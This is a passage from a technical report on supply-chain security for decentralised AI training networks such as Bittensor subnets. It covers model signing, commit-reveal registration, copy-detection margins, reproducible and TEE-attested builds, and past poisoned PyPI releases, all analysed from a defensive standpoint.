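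Support for signing is uneven across model hubs. Google tested automatic signing on its hub, Kaggle, where a prototype signed each model during upload with the uploader's hub identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). This requires almost no effort from developers, but it can't reveal tampering that happened before the upload, and it would also sign an upload from a stolen account. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) describes the same weakness in software registries, where a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced short-term login credentials that replace stored tokens for automated uploads (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). These control who may upload a model but don't sign it.

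Checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's model-serving software automatically compares checksums, but users have to verify the signature themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced an early version of a tool that stops a program from starting if its model fails verification. As of July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) still described enforcement on the download path as manual. Many people also run quantized copies made by third parties. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on such a copy does not prove that it came from the signed original.

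### Signatures among strangers

All these developers are organisations that users already know by name. The verifier has to tell the software whose signature to accept, and according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has no sensible default. A company that uses NVIDIA's models can enter NVIDIA's certificate, but a validator on an open network receives files from people it doesn't know.

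If the network accepts every registered key, signatures keep nobody out. It could instead keep a list of approved signers, but then whoever maintains the list decides who may take part. CoSAI leaves the decision to each user, who can stop trusting a signer caught making a false claim. That works for companies, which can't easily replace their names, but an anonymous attacker can get a new key for free and return as a newcomer.

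Signatures do provide continuity. If the same key signs 500 updates, a validator knows that the same party, or someone with access to its key, submitted them all. The network can give keys with a long record more influence and limit new ones. An attacker then has to do useful work for a while before attacking, or buy a key from someone who has. Such a sale is hard to detect because the key works the same way for its new owner. Continuity therefore makes an attack harder, but it is weak evidence of the signer's intentions.

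Requiring a login would make false identities only slightly harder to obtain, because one person can open several accounts and attackers can buy them. Honest participants would also lose their anonymity.

#### Stolen keys

If a thief copies an ordinary signing key, the owner needs a way to tell everyone to stop accepting it. A certificate issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates, but this protects only verifiers who check an up-to-date copy. A bare key has no issuer, so the network needs its own revocation record. Anonymous miners also have trouble proving ownership, because the thief and the owner hold the same key and each can claim to be the victim. One solution is for the miner to register two keys at the start, one for daily signing and one kept offline and used only to replace the first.

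After a key is stolen, validators also have to decide whether to accept signatures made before the theft. Rejecting them all would discard the owner's honest work, but trusting the date inside the file would let the thief backdate new signatures. Validators need a time recorded by someone other than the signer, which a public log or ledger can provide. With Sigstore, the owner of a stolen account has to recover it and publish the period when the thief controlled it. The thief's entries stay in the log permanently and still pass the standard checks, so users need a separate list of signatures to reject.

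#### Central parties

Sigstore frees signers from looking after keys, but it relies on several organisations. A corrupt or hacked login provider could issue a token for anyone's account, and an honest certificate authority and log would accept it. A corrupt certificate authority could issue a certificate without a login. In either case, the forged signature would need a log entry to pass a full check, so the real owner could find it there. The log operator can't forge a signature alone, but could refuse entries or show people different versions of the log.

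These parties can also exclude people. If a provider closes a miner's account, the miner can no longer sign under that identity, even if the network's own rules would allow it. The signing software lets a network avoid the public service by running its own certificate authority and log, but the network then has to choose who runs them. Several independent operators would be safer than one, but the network would also need a rule for choosing them.

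Known developers who release the network's software can reasonably use Sigstore, since they want people to recognise their names. Keys they control suit miners better. Each miner already has such a key for their blockchain account, but blockchains often use signature schemes that the OMS software does not support. A miner may therefore need a second key for OMS, which they can approve by signing a short statement with the account key.

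### Quantum computers and signatures that have to last

Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* shows that the OMS software signs with elliptic-curve cryptography when the user supplies a bare key or a hardware device. In this kind of cryptography, the private key is a secret number k, and the public key is a point Q on a curve:

Q = k · G

G is a fixed, public point. Computing Q from k is easy, but finding k from Q would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps on a common 256-bit curve. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would find k efficiently on a large enough quantum computer. It would also break RSA, another common signature scheme, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from any public key of either kind and sign as the key's owner.

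Shor's algorithm exploits mathematical structure that hash functions lack. The best general quantum method for finding a second file with a given SHA-256 digest, Grover's algorithm, reduces the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. Quantum computers could in theory also speed up the search for collisions, but the fastest known method needs an enormous quantum memory. A registry of SHA-256 digests would therefore remain useful even after the signatures beside them became worthless.

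An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, once the encryption is broken. Breaking a signature algorithm doesn't undo checks already made, but someone who checks a signature in 2040 may be unable to tell it from a backdated forgery made in 2039. A log entry or ledger record from before the break would help show that the signature is genuine. But log operators sign their roots with similar algorithms, so the evidence is strongest if independent parties have kept copies of the old roots.

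NIST approved two replacement signature schemes in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce larger signatures. An elliptic-curve signature can take up 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 7,856 for the smallest version of SLH-DSA. The difference is negligible for a 2-gigabyte update. But signatures for 130,000 updates stored on a blockchain would take up about 8 megabytes with elliptic curves and a gigabyte with SLH-DSA. Keeping the signatures beside the files and putting only their digests on the chain would save space there.

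Developers can also sign the same manifest with an old and a new algorithm and require both signatures to be valid, so an attacker would have to break both algorithms. OMS makes it fairly easy to add a signature to an existing model, because signatures are separate files.

In a draft plan from November 2024, NIST proposed to disallow elliptic-curve and RSA signatures after 2035. The advice that accompanied the US agencies' warning of 2 December 2026 was about encryption, so it set no new date for replacing signatures, but the old ones may become unsafe before 2035. Signatures on released models and on the keys that authorise other keys are the most urgent to replace, since people may rely on them for years. Signatures on individual updates can wait longer, because validators check most of them within minutes, though auditors may later need proof of when each one was made.

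## Registering a contribution on a shared ledger before it is judged

Miners can backdate a signature, so it does not prove which of two miners had a model first. A blockchain can help because it adds entries in batches, called blocks, whose order nobody can later change. Several networks therefore make miners register a model on the chain before validators test it. Bittensor's Subnet 9 worked this way in 2024, when its miners still competed with complete models.

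### Subnet 9 in 2024

Macrocosmos, Taoverse and colleagues (2024), in *LLM pretraining*, describe the contest, which began in November 2023 and had paid miners an estimated $5 million by August 2024. A submission went through five steps:

1. The miner trained a model and uploaded the weights, without any code, to a public repository on Hugging Face.
2. The miner wrote a short record to the chain, giving the repository and the model's hash. The number of the block served as the date.
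3. Each validator read the record, downloaded the model and checked it against the registered hash.
4. The validator drew random batches of text from FineWeb Edu, a huge public collection of web pages, and measured how well each model predicted them.
5. The validator converted the results into scores and posted them to the chain, which paid the miners.

According to *Miner*, Macrocosmos' guide for participants, each miner could have only one model in the contest, and the latest record counted. The chain's rate limit allowed one upload every 20 minutes.

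The record was tiny. Related Bittensor code limits it to 128 bytes, divided like this:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Revision of the repository (a Git commit identifier) | 40 |
| SHA-256 digest of the model | 44 |
| Number of the competition | 2 |
| Separators | 4 |
| Left for the names of the account and repository | 38 |

A SHA-256 digest written in the usual 64 characters would leave only 18 bytes for the names, so the code uses base64, which is shorter. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits take up 14 gigabytes, about a hundred million times the size of the record.

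The revision identifies which version validators should download. It is also a digest of the repository, but Git normally computes it with SHA-1, which is weaker than SHA-256, so a validator should rely on the SHA-256 value.

By early 2025 the subnet was running contests for models of 3 and 14 billion parameters, as Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9* explains. IOTA, the joint-training design, replaced these contests in June 2025, partly because miners hoarded good models. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 IOTA* gives another reason, that every miner had to fit a whole model on its own hardware. Neither problem involves registration, which contests on other subnets still use.

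### What committing first achieves

Suppose a miner registers a model's digest in block 100 and validators choose the test text in block 110. If the miner then trains on that text and replaces the files in the repository, the new files will not match the registered digest. Registration also means that all validators test the same version and can settle disputes about who registered first by comparing block numbers.

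The chain doesn't check any of this, so it accepts the digest of a file that does not exist, or of somebody else's file. An early entry shows that the miner knew the digest by that block, not that the miner trained the model. If a repository becomes public before its record reaches the chain, a rival can download the model and register it first. Miners are safer if they keep the repository private until the entry is final.

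Validators also have to choose test data that miners cannot predict. On Subnet 9, validators drew their own random batches. According to the model card from dendriteholdings, Teutonic, the current contest on Subnet 3, uses the hash of the submission's block to select the text, so the reigning model and its challenger are tested on the same samples. Nobody knows that hash until the block exists, and afterwards anyone with the data and the rules can repeat the selection. A little room for cheating remains, since a miner who also produces blocks could discard one that leads to an unfavourable test.

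A miner could also submit the same model under many keys and hope that one of them draws an easy test. Distil, a contest on Subnet 97 to compress a very large model into a smaller one, allows each key one permanent submission, so a miner who wants another try has to register a new key and pay again (unarbos, *Distil*, 2026). Subnet 120, called Affine, has the same limit. A participant's notes from August 2026, *Affine SN120 mining harness*, show that Affine selects each test by hashing the miner's key together with the hash of the block in which the miner revealed the submission.

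An unpredictable test does little good if miners can learn the entire pool of questions. Affine's pool is public and held 9,871 conversation turns until 8 August 2026, when it grew to 18,384. According to the notes, the validator had closed a loophole for memorised answers two days earlier. Teutonic draws on more than four trillion tokens, far too many to memorise.

Subnet 47 uses early registration for an audit. Feval's *Better models. Proven in public* describes how miners fix the revisions of a model and of 10,000 recorded answers before they know which 320 answers validators will replay. If 100 of the answers are false and replaying always exposes a false one, the chance that the audit misses them all is about 4 percent:

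(1 − 320/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

With only ten false answers, the chance rises to 72 percent. A miner who knew the sample in advance could make those 320 answers genuine and invent the rest.

### A copy with one weight changed

Every model in these contests becomes public, so miners can copy the leader. Suppose a rival downloads the best model on Subnet 9, changes the last binary digit of one of its 7 billion weights, and uploads the result. The new file has an unrelated digest and a valid signature from the rival's key, but its predictions are practically identical to the original's. A check for duplicate digests would miss the copy, and without a further rule the two models would split the wins by chance.

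Subnet 9 dealt with this by giving the earlier model an advantage. The newer model wins a batch of text only if

L(new) < (1 − ε) · L(old)

Here L is the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, and ε is the required margin. In August 2024, ε was 0.5 percent. The best 7-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.593 on FineWeb Edu. A copy that scores the same on a batch loses, because it would need a perplexity below 8.550 to win. The subnet also ran a trial contest with ε at 0.1 percent, where the copy would need a perplexity below 8.584.

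The rule ensures that a copy ranks below the original, but the copier's pay depends on the size of the gap. Validators computed each model's share of the rewards from its win rate R, the fraction of its comparisons that it won:

share of model i = exp(Rᵢ/0.01) / (exp(R₁/0.01) + exp(R₂/0.01) + …)

Macrocosmos and colleagues report that this gave 96 percent to the best model. If the copy loses every batch to the original but does as well as the original does against all the others, its pay depends on how many models are compared. With ten models, its win rate is one ninth lower than the original's, and its pay is negligible. With 200 models, its win rate is only 1/199 lower, and it would earn about 60 percent as much as the original. The margin therefore works best when validators compare a few leading models at a time.

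Registering a model first does not protect the original miner's investment. A rival can start from the best model, train it a little further, reach 8.54 and take nearly all the rewards. The subnet's designers wanted miners to build on one another's work like this, and the mining software had an option to load the current best model. A miner can sabotage this reuse while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged, for example by shrinking certain weights so far that further training barely alters them, or by enlarging rarely used ones so that training goes wrong. Checking the digest does not detect such sabotage, because the digest of a sabotaged model is still valid.

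Miners could also profit by holding back better models and releasing them only when a rival caught up. Macrocosmos and colleagues planned to counter this by letting the margin ε shrink over time, and *Validator*, the subnet's guide for validators, describes a margin that depends on the age of the earlier model. A shrinking margin makes hoarding riskier because a rival needs a smaller improvement to win, but it also helps copiers who have done only a little training.

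Newer contests define the margin differently:

| Contest | Lead a new model needs |
|---|---|
| Subnet 9, August 2024 | Perplexity 0.5 percent lower on a batch |
| Subnet 3, June to August 2026 | Average loss lower by more than 0.0015, even at the cautious end of the estimate |
| Subnet 97, May 2026 | Combined test score 5 percent higher |
| Subnet 120, August 2026 | Score higher by more than 0.02 and by more than three standard errors |

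Subnet 3's threshold corresponds to about 0.15 percent in perplexity. Its validators resample the test results 10,000 times to estimate how far luck could explain a challenger's lead. On Subnet 97, unarbos reports that the best model used to lose its place through noise alone in about 27 percent of rounds. Raising the margin from 3 to 5 percent, along with other changes to the scoring, cut this to under 6 percent. However, a high margin also means that small but real improvements earn nothing.

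Subnet 97 also checks for copies directly. If two models have the same SHA-256 digest, validators keep the one with the earlier block number and disqualify the other. They also record the models' internal activity on a few prompts and disqualify any match with a cosine similarity above 0.99999. This would catch the copy with one changed weight, but a copier can escape it by training the model further.

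Merging models makes it hard to tell copying from new work. *sn120-ring-r34-3085*, a candidate for Subnet 120, starts from one public model, moves its weights 85 percent of the way towards the reigning winner's and adds part of a third miner's adapter. This changes all 1,045 tensors, so no digest of the sources matches the result. If such a merge passes the margin, validators can't tell from the score whether the miner did any training.

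### Hiding a submission until the deadline

When a contribution is registered in plain view, others may be able to read the transaction during the short time it usually waits before entering a block. On many blockchains, a rival could copy the record and pay for faster processing so that the copy enters the chain first, a practice known as front-running. A rule that favours the earlier entry would then reward the rival instead of the original contributor.

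A commit-reveal scheme keeps the details secret until the deadline. Suppose a miner called Alice has a model with digest d. She chooses a long random number s, called a salt, and computes a commitment:

c = H(d ‖ s ‖ Alice's public key ‖ round number)

The scheme then has four steps:

1. Before the deadline, Alice posts c and keeps d, s and the model private.
2. The deadline passes, and the network accepts no more commitments for this round.
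3. Alice publishes d, s and the location of the files.
4. Validators recompute the hash with the public key of whoever posted the commitment. If it equals c, they download the model and check its digest against d.

Suppose Bob copies c while it is waiting and posts it as his own. After Alice publishes d and s, he publishes the same values. Validators recompute the hash with Bob's key, get a value other than c and reject his entry. To succeed, he would have needed to post H(d ‖ s ‖ Bob's public key ‖ round number) before the deadline, when he didn't know d or s.

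*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) proposes a network that trains and merges specialist models. It uses commitments of the form H(result ‖ nonce), where the nonce is the salt. This formula omits the contributor's public key, which is essential to prevent copying. With that formula alone, Bob could post Alice's commitment as his own and repeat her reveal, and both reveals would match their commitments. Rejecting duplicates would not help, because if Bob's copy entered the chain first, the network would reject Alice's. The implementation has passed unit tests but has not run on a public network.

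The salt matters most when a rival could guess the hidden value. Bittensor offers a commit-reveal scheme for validators' scores, which other validators might otherwise copy instead of doing the tests. Someone could hash many likely lists of scores and look for a match, but this is infeasible without knowing the salt. According to Bittensor's code documentation, the hash is computed from the validator's key, the subnet, the miners' numbers, the scores, a salt and a version number.

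Miners use similar schemes for models. In synapseml's *sn46-zipcode-onnx*, a model for predicting house prices on Subnet 46, the miner added a small record file "for commit-reveal", labelled 8648516-14. In Bittensor's numbering, the label refers to entry 14 in block 8,648,516, so a validator can look up the commitment and see when the miner made it.

Commit-reveal could also have prevented miners from copying each other's updates, a problem Gauntlet had to handle. Miners would have posted commitments first and opened their storage buckets after the deadline. This would have delayed every round, because validators could not start downloading until the buckets opened. Miners could have shortened the delay by uploading encrypted files early and publishing the decryption key at the deadline.

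A miner can also commit to several models, wait for the others to reveal, and reveal only the most promising one. Kim and Park penalise anyone whose reveal does not match the commitment. A network also needs a penalty for not revealing, such as losing a deposit. Once a model is public, anyone can copy it in the next round, so the network still needs a margin.

### Keeping the weights available

A registered digest is useless for checking a model that nobody can download. On Subnet 9, the weights were on Hugging Face, where a miner could delete the repository or make it private, and Hugging Face could disable it. Validators kept copies, but their software removed old ones. *Validator* recommends at least 2 terabytes of disk space, enough for about 140 models of 14 gigabytes. If everyone deletes a model, its digest remains on the chain, but an auditor can no longer test the model or find out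 what was wrong with it.

Subnet 97 uses a penalty to keep models online. About every ten minutes, its validators check that each repository is still public and that its revision has not changed. Comparing revisions takes much less computation than hashing the weights again, though it relies on Hugging Face to report the right revision. Validators disqualify a miner who deletes or alters a model, and the miner earns nothing from it. This gives the current winner a good reason to keep its model online, but gives miners who have already lost little reason to do the same.

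Storing a file on a single host is cheap and fast, but one company's decision or failure can remove it. Content-addressed storage uses the file's digest as its address, as on the Hippius page for a Teutonic challenger. Any computer with a copy can supply the file, and the user can check it against the address, but the address doesn't ensure that anyone keeps a copy. OpenGradient's *Model Hub* promises models a "permanent home" on Walrus, a decentralised storage network, and OpenGradient's *Model Management* says that uploading a new version never changes the addresses of existing files. But owners can delete a model repository in the settings, so an auditor should not assume that everything registered there will remain easy to find.

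Replicated storage keeps copies of a file on several machines. Kim and Park use erasure coding to reduce the space this takes. It splits a file into four pieces and computes two extra ones. Any four of the six are enough to rebuild the file, so it survives the loss of any two machines if each holds one piece. Three full copies also survive two losses, but they take up three times the size of the file, while the six pieces take up one and a half times.

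The saving makes losing the file more likely. If each machine fails independently with a probability of 10 percent, the chance of losing all three full copies is 0.1 percent, while the chance of losing at least three of the six pieces is about 1.6 percent. Kim and Park therefore also aim to keep three to five copies of every piece, which brings the total to between 4.5 and 7.5 times the file's size. Storing all of Covenant-72B's roughly 130,000 updates this way, at 2 gigabytes each, would take between 1.2 and 2 petabytes. A network could reasonably keep the accepted updates for a limited audit period and only the main checkpoints after that.

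These calculations also assume that different people run the machines. On an open network, one operator could hold all six pieces under different names and delete them together. A dishonest host could also send a file to some validators and refuse it to others, who would disagree about whether the miner had submitted anything. The chain alone can't resolve this disagreement. One solution is to count a submission only if a set number of validators confirm before a deadline that they have downloaded it.

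### Old versions that still pass

An old model's digest and signature remain valid after a newer version replaces it. In a rollback attack, an attacker exploits this by giving users an outdated version with a known backdoor. Checking the digest and signature doesn't reveal the attack, so the user's software must also check whether a newer version exists.

A ledger can provide this information if the software looks up the latest entry before every download. Subnet 9's validators did so, since each miner's most recent record replaced the earlier ones. Users are not protected if they take the digest from an old web page, or if their only connection to the chain runs through an attacker who hides recent blocks. Developers can reduce the second risk by giving each release a higher version number than the last and having the software refuse any number lower than the highest it has seen. New users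 have no earlier number to compare, so their software should request the latest block from several independent computers.

A miner on Subnet 9 who wanted to return to an earlier model could register it again, but the new record had a later block number, so the model lost its advantage over rivals registered in between. Subnets 97 and 120 prevent re-registration by allowing each key only one submission.

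Sometimes a whole network needs to return to an earlier model, for example after someone discovers a backdoor in the current best one. The network can register the old model's digest again under a new, higher version number, so that users' software accepts the change. This works only if someone has kept the old weights.

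## Verified builds for the software the network runs

Participants carry out all the checks described so far with a client program, a wallet that holds their keys, and the validators' scoring code. A tampered version of this software could accept a file whose digest doesn't match, or steal the key that signs a miner's contributions. Most participants install the software as a finished package, often from PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, instead of compiling it themselves. They assume that the package matches the source code other people have read.

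It is hard to check whether a compiled program matches its source code, because compiled code is difficult to read. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, the released program contained malicious code that was not in the source code. Verified builds are meant to expose such differences.

### Signed build records

Many projects build their releases on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which fetches the source code from the project's repository, compiles it and publishes the result. The service can also write and sign a provenance attestation, which lists the repository, the exact revision, the build process, the dependencies and the digest of the finished package.

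Before installing the package, the user's software verifies the signature and compares the digest. It also has to check that the repository and the build service are the expected ones. Anyone can copy a public project, add malware to the copy and have the same service build it. The attestation for that build would still be valid.

SLSA's *Build* defines levels for such records. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard, and version 1.2 has these build levels:

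| Level | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Anyone can forge the record, which may be unsigned |
| L2 | A hosted service writes and signs the record | An attacker can still tamper with the build itself |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the project's build steps | The source code or its dependencies may be malicious |

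A build runs the project's own scripts, so at L2 a malicious script might be able to read the service's signing key and write a false record. At L3, the script would have to exploit a serious flaw in the service to reach the key. L3 also forbids one build from affecting another, for example by leaving a poisoned file in a shared cache.

None of the build levels covers the source code. If a maintainer adds a backdoor to the repository, an L3 service will build the code as written and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA version 1.2 therefore brought back a separate Source track, whose second level concerns the history of the code.

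According to SLSA, L3 also makes stolen upload credentials much less useful, because a thief would have to attack the build process as well. This is true only if users' software rejects packages that have no attestation. Otherwise, the thief can build the package on their own machine and upload it without one.

Google has proposed applying SLSA to model training as well, treating training as the build and the data as a dependency. Existing build services suit only training that doesn't need GPUs, so they can't be used for the large models that open networks now train.

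### Rebuilding from source

Users can avoid relying on the build service if other people can repeat the build. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, instructions and build environment gets the same output, bit for bit. An independent rebuilder compiles the source and compares the digest of the result with that of the published package. If the digests match, either the published package came from the stated source or the same fault affected both builds.

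Most software needs some work before it builds this way. A compiler may write the current time into the program, or the name of the folder it ran in. Parallel builds can finish their parts in a different order each time. Developers can replace the current time with the date of the last change to the source, but they also have to find and fix every other difference, including those in the program's dependencies. Some differences can't be removed, such as those caused by a signature inside a firmware image, because many signature algorithms use a fresh random number each time.

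Debian, a widely used version of Linux, shows that most packages can be made reproducible with enough effort. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reported on 9 May 2026 that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the next release, and 98.3 percent of those that run on any type of processor. In trixie, the release before it, the figures were 95.6 and 91.7 percent. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at about 83 percent, but about fifteen source packages accounted for the failures in each group.

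On the same day, Debian began to block new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce, along with updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for an exception. A log of the release team's decisions, Debian (2026), includes one such exception, for the package bpftune on one type of processor.

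Reproducibility protects users only if somebody rebuilds the packages and users learn the results. Levsen counted only five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian, and asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. A way to publish and compare the rebuilders' results still had to be developed.

Rebuilders can also share a fault. Debian's rebuilders recreate the original build environment from a file that records it, so they use the same compiler. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself, while all the source code looks clean. Everyone who uses that compiler will get the same backdoored program with the same digest. David Wheeler addressed this by compiling the compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then using the result to compile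 the same source again. If the final compiler differs from the original, something is wrong.

A network's client software usually depends on GPU libraries that the chip maker distributes only as compiled files. Rebuilders can check that everyone used the same copy of such a library, but they can't rebuild it.

### Building inside a trusted execution environment

A third route is to run the build inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose hardware signs a statement of what ran. It needs neither a reproducible build nor an honest build service, but users have to trust the maker of the hardware. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, describe a system that works like this:

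1. The build server starts a fresh TEE from a public system image.
2. A small supervising program inside the TEE opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, and the sandbox downloads the source code.
3. The supervisor stores the hash of the source before any build step runs and refuses to change it later.
4. The sandbox builds the program and reports the hash of the result.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurements of the system image and the hashes of the source and the result. The system then enters the statement in a public log.

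The sandbox is necessary because the TEE protects its contents from the server's owner but not from each other. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could replace the stored hash of the source with the hash of harmless code.

Hugenroth and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves by building eleven programs, including five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. Starting the TEE took about 42 seconds. Building all eleven took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, 14 percent longer. A stronger sandbox, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system, raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62 percent longer than on the ordinary server. One program, the text editor NeoVim, took 69 percent longer. These delays are modest for client software that changes every few weeks.

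Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, present a similar tool from their company, Confidential.ai, which runs on AMD and Intel processors. Kettle writes a provenance record in SLSA's format and asks the processor to sign a report with a 64-byte field that software can fill in:

report data = SHA-256(provenance record) ‖ nonce

Whoever requests the build chooses the nonce, a number that prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. To check a program, a user's software verifies the processor's signature, compares the hash of the record with the report, and compares the hash of the program with the record. It must also check that the measurement of the system image, which is the hash of everything loaded when the TEE started, matches a known value. Kettle's image is reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild it and work out the measurement themselves. Kettle doesn't yet have an inner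 sandbox, so it has less protection against malicious build scripts than the system of Hugenroth and colleagues.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given program. Research on this method is at an early stage, but it needs neither rebuilding nor special hardware.

### Attacks on the hardware's signature

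Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks on the hardware that these builds rely on. Some require physical access to the server. KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, which an attacker such as a data centre maintenance worker could carry out without leaving a trace. TEE.fail, announced in October 2025, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to watch the data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted secret attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its statements, from fully updated machines. According to SC Media, the researchers built the device from cheap off-the-shelf electronics, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem.

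An attestation key is far more valuable to an attacker than access to a single build. If a user's software accepts a report from any genuine processor, an attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home, and sign a false report that a backdoored client was built from the official source code in an approved system image. The attacker does not need to run the build or have access to the project's own server. Users would be safer if their software accepted only named machines, but someone would have to choose those machines.

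Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from their threat model, partly because such attacks take specialised equipment. TEE.fail weakens that argument. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that many attacks that leak secrets don't matter for builds, which need to be correct but not confidential. The attestation key must still stay secret, because build reports are worthless if someone else can sign them. Hugenroth and colleagues accept this and would respond to a leaked key by revoking and rebuilding everything from the affected machines, but someone would first have to notice the leak.

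Other attacks need only control of the server's software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changes how an AMD processor routes data internally, so that its security chip sets up the memory protection wrongly. The attacker can then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, uses a different software method to break the integrity of programs in AMD's TEE. Kettle is supposed to withstand exactly this kind of malicious host software. Firmware updates can close some of these holes, and Kettle lets users set a minimum firmware version. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described DDRop, which affects both Intel and AMD. It makes the memory silently drop some changes, so the processor keeps reading old data. The attacker needs control of the server's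 software and brief physical access.

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same build in TEEs from several hardware makers and accepting the program only if all the results match. One sound TEE is then enough to expose a false result. But the results can match only if the build is reproducible, so this doesn't help with the packages that are hard to build reproducibly, which were the reason TEE builds were attractive. It also offers little protection if one attack works on hardware from all the chosen makers, and TEE.fail and DDRop both work on Intel and AMD.

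Despite these attacks, a report from a TEE build server in a well-run data centre is still useful evidence for an open network alongside a rebuild, because the server is hard for an outsider to reach. A report from a machine in a miner's own home is much weaker evidence.

### Three poisoned releases

Attackers have repeatedly targeted the packages that people on these networks install. Two of the three incidents below hit Bittensor's own software, and the third hit a popular AI library. They differ in how the bad package reached PyPI, so different checks would have stopped them.

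#### Bittensor 6.12.2, May 2024

On 22 May 2024, an attacker used leaked PyPI credentials to upload a package called Bittensor 6.12.2 before the developers released the real one. Manifold, a company that helped with the response, reports in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that only one file differed from the real version. The developers' release script produced an error when they ran it that evening, and Manifold suggests that they may have missed the error because a long blockchain upgrade was under way.

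The package stole private keys, and on 2 July the attacker used them. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) puts the loss at about 32,000 TAO, Bittensor's currency, then worth $8 million. The package put at risk people who installed it between 22 and 29 May and then used their keys for certain operations.

Investigating the failed upload would have been the easiest way to catch this. Anyone who compared the package with the public repository would also have found the changed file, and had 41 days to warn people before the theft. Attestations would have worked too if the project had published them and users' software had required them, because the attacker had a password for PyPI but no control over the project's build process.

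#### bittensor-wallet 4.0.2, March 2026

The second attack targeted the library that stores and uses participants' keys. According to Likhith (2026), in *bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 Compromised on PyPI*, the malicious version was uploaded at about 05:06 UTC on 15 March and withdrawn at about 12:06 on 17 March. Likhith calls this about 48 hours, but the times are 55 hours apart. The public GitHub repository never contained the malicious code. Likhith does not explain how the attacker was able to publish.

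The project's normal release process created an attestation, but the bad release had none. The attacker had deleted that step from the copy of the release instructions inside the package, and Likhith presents the deletion as the reason the attestation was missing. But the repository was unchanged, so the edited copy probably had no effect on the official build service. A package built elsewhere would have lacked the official attestation anyway.

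GitHub's verification command would have rejected version 4.0.2, but the ordinary installation command doesn't run that check and installed the package without any error. Users who had pinned version 4.0.1 and its digest were safe until they upgraded. Anyone who upgraded and copied the new digest from PyPI would have got the digest of the malicious file.

Rebuilding would have caught the attack only if the rebuilder started from the right source. The attacker had also put the malicious code in the source archive that PyPI offered for 4.0.2. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, compiled the malicious program from that archive for its tests. A rebuilder who used the archive could have reproduced the bad package exactly and declared it genuine. The source has to come from the public repository, at a revision that other people can inspect. The attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 used a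 similar gap, hiding a malicious file in a release archive but leaving it out of the repository.

#### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is an AI library with almost 60 million downloads. On 4 December 2024 an attacker got a malicious version onto PyPI through a flaw in the project's automated build process. Schneier (2024) notes in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that someone had already reported this flaw. Four malicious versions were released in two rounds.

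The packages in the first round had valid attestations. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attestations and the public Sigstore log correctly showed that the project's own build process had published the packages. Investigators could therefore rule out a stolen upload token and look for malicious code in the repository or the build. They found that the attacker had targeted a cache that the build process used.

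In the second round, the attacker used an old upload token that the project had never revoked. The packages uploaded with it had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository.

An attestation requirement would have stopped the second round but not the first. Rebuilding from the public repository with an empty cache would have produced packages that differed from the first round's, but rebuilders could have recognised this as an attack only if the project's builds were normally reproducible. SLSA L3's rule that builds must not affect one another is also meant to prevent this kind of cache poisoning.

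| Incident | Require an attestation from the official build | Rebuild from the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor 6.12.2 | Stops it, if the project publishes attestations | Reveals it |
| bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 | Stops it | Reveals it |
| Ultralytics, first round | Lets it through | Reveals it, if the rebuilder avoids the poisoned cache |
| Ultralytics, second round | Stops it | Reveals it |

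The last column assumes reproducible builds. Neither check would help against an attacker who got malicious code into the repository itself.

### Refusing software without an attestation

The wallet attack shows that attestations achieve little if checking them is optional. The official releases had attestations, the malicious one didn't, and people installed it anyway. PyPI expected attacks like the second round on Ultralytics to become less effective once installation tools record where a package normally comes from and warn users when evidence of that origin is missing.

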